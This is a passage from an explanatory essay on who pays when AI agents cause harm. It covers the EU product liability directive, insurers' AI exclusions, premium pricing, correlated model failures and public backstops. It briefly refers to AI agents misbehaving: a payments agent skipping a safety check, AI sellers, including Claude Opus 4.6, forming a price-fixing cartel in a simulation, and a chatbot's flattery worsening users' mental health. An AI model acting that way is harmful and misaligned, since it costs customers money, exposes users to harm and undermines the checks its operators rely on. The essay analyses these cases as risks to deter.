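Several of the rules matter for late harm:

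- The right to compensation expires 10 years after the product goes on the market, unless the victim has already sued. The limit is 25 years if a personal injury took too long to appear for the victim to sue in time.
- Within those limits, victims have three years to sue from when they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who was liable.
- A manufacturer remains responsible for defects caused by its own software updates, or by a failure to supply necessary safety updates, while it controls the software.
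- No contract can take away a victim's rights under the directive.

Victims still have to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. But once a claim is plausible, the company must disclose relevant evidence. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that a defect or causal link is likely, the court must presume it, and the company can then try to rebut it. These rules should raise q.

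Under the directive, a manufacturer can escape liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Suppose a health agent gives dangerous advice once in 100,000 uses. By the rule of three, a developer would need 300,000 trials without a failure to rule out a failure rate that high, which is possible in principle but more than most developers could afford. The defence depends on what could be discovered, not on what a particular company could afford to look for, which seems to favour the victim. But courts have yet to decide how this applies to AI. Countries may also keep existing laws that deny manufacturers this defence, or remove it for particular kinds of product.

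The directive's largest gap is in the kinds of loss it covers. People can claim for death, injury, damage to property or loss of data, but companies can't claim at all. Injury includes medically recognized psychological harm, but property and data used only for work don't count. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) notes that a company selling an agent under its own brand will be liable for harm to people but not for lost money, and that JPMorgan leaves the customer to bear an agent's losses. A person with a diagnosed delusional disorder, like the one alleged in a US lawsuit against OpenAI, might have a claim under the directive, but the victims of a $2 million payment error would have to rely on a contract or another law.

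The directive does not require manufacturers to carry insurance either. If a liable company is bankrupt, countries may compensate victims through a special scheme, but they don't have to.

EU countries must write the directive into national law by December 9, 2026, and victims generally can't use it against a private company until their country has done so. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reports that Austria's government had not put a bill before parliament five days before the deadline. Such delays are common. *EU targets majority of member states for missed deadlines on key reforms* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that the European Commission had just begun proceedings against countries late with other directives, giving them two months to respond.

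A separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, might have filled some of the gaps, but the Commission withdrew it. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes renewed calls for such a law after recent incidents with AI agents. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that lawmakers are divided. One Green member of the European Parliament argued, "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative."

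### Insurers are removing AI from ordinary policies

Many companies are insured against some AI risks that their insurers never charged for. For example, an insurer may have to pay under an older liability policy if a client's chatbot defames someone. Insurers call this silent coverage. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that it made up over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents in March 2026. Its authors come from insurers, universities and AI companies. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which maintains a safety standard for agents and so has an interest in how this market develops, as the paper discloses.

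Insurers have begun to remove the silent coverage. In November 2025, the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators to let them exclude AI risks. WR Berkley's proposed exclusion would apply to any claim resulting from any use of AI, according to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*.

The Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. The broadest removes general liability cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation (Jergler, 2026, *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*). Trout and colleagues report that US regulators have approved over 80% of insurers' AI exclusion forms.

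Cyber insurers have been more cautious. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) found that they were mostly clarifying how existing policies apply to AI. Some were discussing whether to exclude losses that a single model causes at many companies. Some might also decide that a costly decision isn't a cyber loss if the agent was working as designed, which could leave the payments company without cover for its shortcut.

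Erin Kenneally, whose company plans to sell insurers evidence about AI risks, says insurers are writing AI out of policies faster than they are writing it in (Hinton, 2026, *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover*). John Doyle, the head of the insurance broker Marsh, warned that broad exclusions could cause "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

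An insurance exclusion gives a company a reason to be careful, because the company must pay for the excluded harm itself. But this incentive extends only up to the amount the company can lose, and victims may go unpaid beyond that.

### What companies can buy instead

Armilla AI, Munich Re and AXA XL sell insurance against specific AI risks, such as a model that performs worse than promised, produces false statements or infringes copyright. Trout and colleagues found standalone AI policies with limits of up to $50 million, which they consider 10 to 100 times too low for the largest users. They also found the policies expensive and often narrow.

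Low coverage limits weaken the price signal. If a policy covered only the first $50 million of the $2 billion loss in the table, the insurer's average cost would be $0.50 a task. Even a perfectly priced policy would do little to discourage a shortcut that saves $10.

The start-up Harbor plans to monitor all of a company's agents, block harmful actions and insure the remaining risk with its own money, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026). Harbor has raised $10 million, so it could not cover many large losses alone.

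### Fewer incidents per use, but larger claims

Trout and colleagues estimate that AI incidents grew by about 100% a year from 2023 to 2025, while usage grew by about 350% a year. At those rates, incidents rose about 4-fold over two years and usage about 20-fold, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80%.

This is encouraging but weak evidence. The incident index mixes press reports with companies' own disclosures, which measure very different things, and the researchers warn that the data are too noisy for strong conclusions. Dividing incidents by current usage also understates harm that arrives late. If usage grows 4.5-fold each year and harm takes a year to appear, this year's incidents come from last year's usage, and the apparent rate is less than a quarter of the true one.

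Over the same period, the largest claims seem to have grown. In 2022, Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy, which a tribunal later made the airline honour. By 2025, a solar company was suing Google over false statements by Google's AI search feature. The company blamed the statements for the loss of contracts worth tens of millions of dollars. Families had also filed wrongful death suits against AI companies.

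The largest of 400 incidents will usually be worse than the largest of 100, so these examples do not prove that a typical incident has become more dangerous. But an insurer has to pay the largest claims whatever made them grow, and agents can now do more damage because people trust them with more important work.

### Pricing a loss that has not happened

Trout and colleagues propose that insurers calculate a premium from the expected loss, which is the cost of an incident times its probability times the amount of use. Insurers would then adjust that figure for the system's design, its industry and the risk of many claims at once, and divide the result by 1 minus their profit margin.

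For the payments company, the expected loss is $2 million × 1/100,000 × 365,000 tasks = $7.3 million a year. With an extra 20% for simultaneous claims and a 10% profit margin (both invented), the premium is

$7.3 million × 1.2 / 0.9 ≈ $9.7 million

or about $27 a task. The company would see at once that its $10 saving was a bad deal. But if the insurer underestimated the error rate by a factor of 50, the average error in forecasts of the riskiest prompts, it would charge only about $0.53 a task and the shortcut would look excellent.

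An insurer can learn faster than any one client. If it covered 100 companies using the same shortcut at full scale, it would see about one error a day. However, claims can take more than a year to affect prices, and clients may have changed their agents by then. Insurers also tend to keep such data to themselves. Trout and colleagues want insurers to share it and governments to require companies to report severe incidents. They cite evidence that insurers have sometimes helped clients hide damaging information to avoid lawsuits.

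For agents without a claims history, the paper recommends realistic tests and deliberate attempts to make the agent fail. Like a developer's own tests, these can easily miss a rare error.

Audits are more promising because an auditor can look for missing safeguards instead of waiting for failures. An auditor who reads the agent's logs could discover that it skips a check, even if the logs showed no errors. The insurer could then charge more until the company restored the check. Nuclear insurers already vary premiums by up to about 40% based on engineers' safety reports. Foster and Young similarly argue that investors need to see a fund manager's positions and strategies as well as the returns.

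Auditors need a standard that tells them what to check. AIUC-1, the standard maintained by Trout's employer, requires new tests every quarter and changes just as often. But passing an audit is also a proxy for safety, and companies may learn to satisfy the auditor without becoming safer. Trout and colleagues acknowledge that a poor standard can be easy to game.

There is some historical support for their optimism. American insurers and anaesthetists pooled malpractice claims to find out what was going wrong, and deaths from anaesthesia fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s. Deaths during surgery are hard to miss, though, so the claims contained the information doctors needed.

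Nuclear power is a closer comparison. With very little data, insurers estimated one serious accident per 400 reactor-years, while a government report estimated one per 20,000. A later study found that the insurers' figure was about right. Experts can therefore sometimes price a rare disaster without a long record. But the nuclear insurers had years to study reactors that changed slowly, whereas a company can replace the model behind its agent overnight.

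Even an insurer that can price late harm may not need to charge for it now. Many professional and cyber policies cover only claims made while the policy is in force. If a harm will take six years to appear, the insurer can leave it out of this year's premium, then raise the price or stop offering coverage before the claims arrive.

### When all the claims arrive together

Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $10 million loss in any year. If the losses are independent, total claims will exceed $40 million in fewer than one year in 200. If one faulty model causes all the losses, the insurer will owe $10 billion about once in 1,000 years and nothing in the other years.

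Regulators typically require insurers to hold enough capital for a 1-in-200-year loss. Applied mechanically, that rule would require $40 million for the independent losses and nothing for the linked ones, because the linked disaster is expected less than once in 200 years. The insurer would then resemble Capital Decimation Partners, earning steady income without holding enough money to cover a crash.

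Correlated failure is a realistic risk because three companies supply the models for over 80% of business use. Tom's Hardware's *Major insurers move to avoid liability for AI lawsuits* describes this risk as one of the main worries behind insurers' exclusions.

Trout and colleagues recommend that, for now, ordinary policies exclude losses from faults in these shared models. The exclusion would protect insurers but would leave their clients without cover when many of them need it at once. It would also cause disputes, because without detailed logs it may be impossible to tell whether the model or the client's own software was at fault.

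For larger disasters, the paper suggests that AI companies form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. A mutual can pay more than any one member could, but it has to watch its members closely. If ten companies share all losses equally and one adopts the payments shortcut, that company saves $10 a task and bears only $2 of the $20 in harm.

Governments could cover the losses that private insurers can't. Under America's Price-Anderson Act, insurers pay roughly the first $500 million of damage from a nuclear accident, the nuclear industry jointly pays about the next $13 billion, and the government is responsible for the rest. Trout and colleagues propose a similar arrangement for AI because they doubt private insurers can cover disasters above about $50 billion.

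A public backstop would help pay victims, but a free one would limit the companies' losses much as bankruptcy does. The paper therefore suggests that governments demand safety measures or premiums in return. It cites evidence that the US backstop for terrorism insurance, which it calls a straight subsidy, has caused moral hazard.

Gabriel Weil, who co-wrote the paper, has proposed a different way to collect early. Courts would award extra damages after a near miss to reflect the disaster that could have happened, so the company would pay while it still had money. Legal scholars disagree about whether larger punitive damages would do more good than harm, and the proposal works only if a smaller accident gives a victim grounds to sue.

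### Harm that nobody claims for

Premiums reflect the claims an insurer expects to pay, which may be much less than the harm. In the earlier vending-machine example, a cartel costs 40 customers a total of $52 a day, or $1.30 each. Hardly anyone would sue over that, so q and the premium are both close to zero. The extra mental health crises in the chatbot example are far more serious, but any victim would find it hard to prove that flattery caused theirs.

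Trout and colleagues accept this limit and describe widely spread social harms as uninsurable because victims can't take them to court. The EU directive lets someone sue on behalf of many victims, which can make small claims worthwhile, but it would not help the vending-machine customers because they lost only money.

A competition authority could fine the cartel without waiting for a customer to sue. Each of the four sellers gains $13 a day, or $4,745 a year. If the authority catches one such cartel in ten, each seller's fine must exceed $47,450 to make a year of price-fixing unprofitable. Claude Opus 4.6 finished its simulated year with about $8,000, so a real business with that much money could not have paid the fine.
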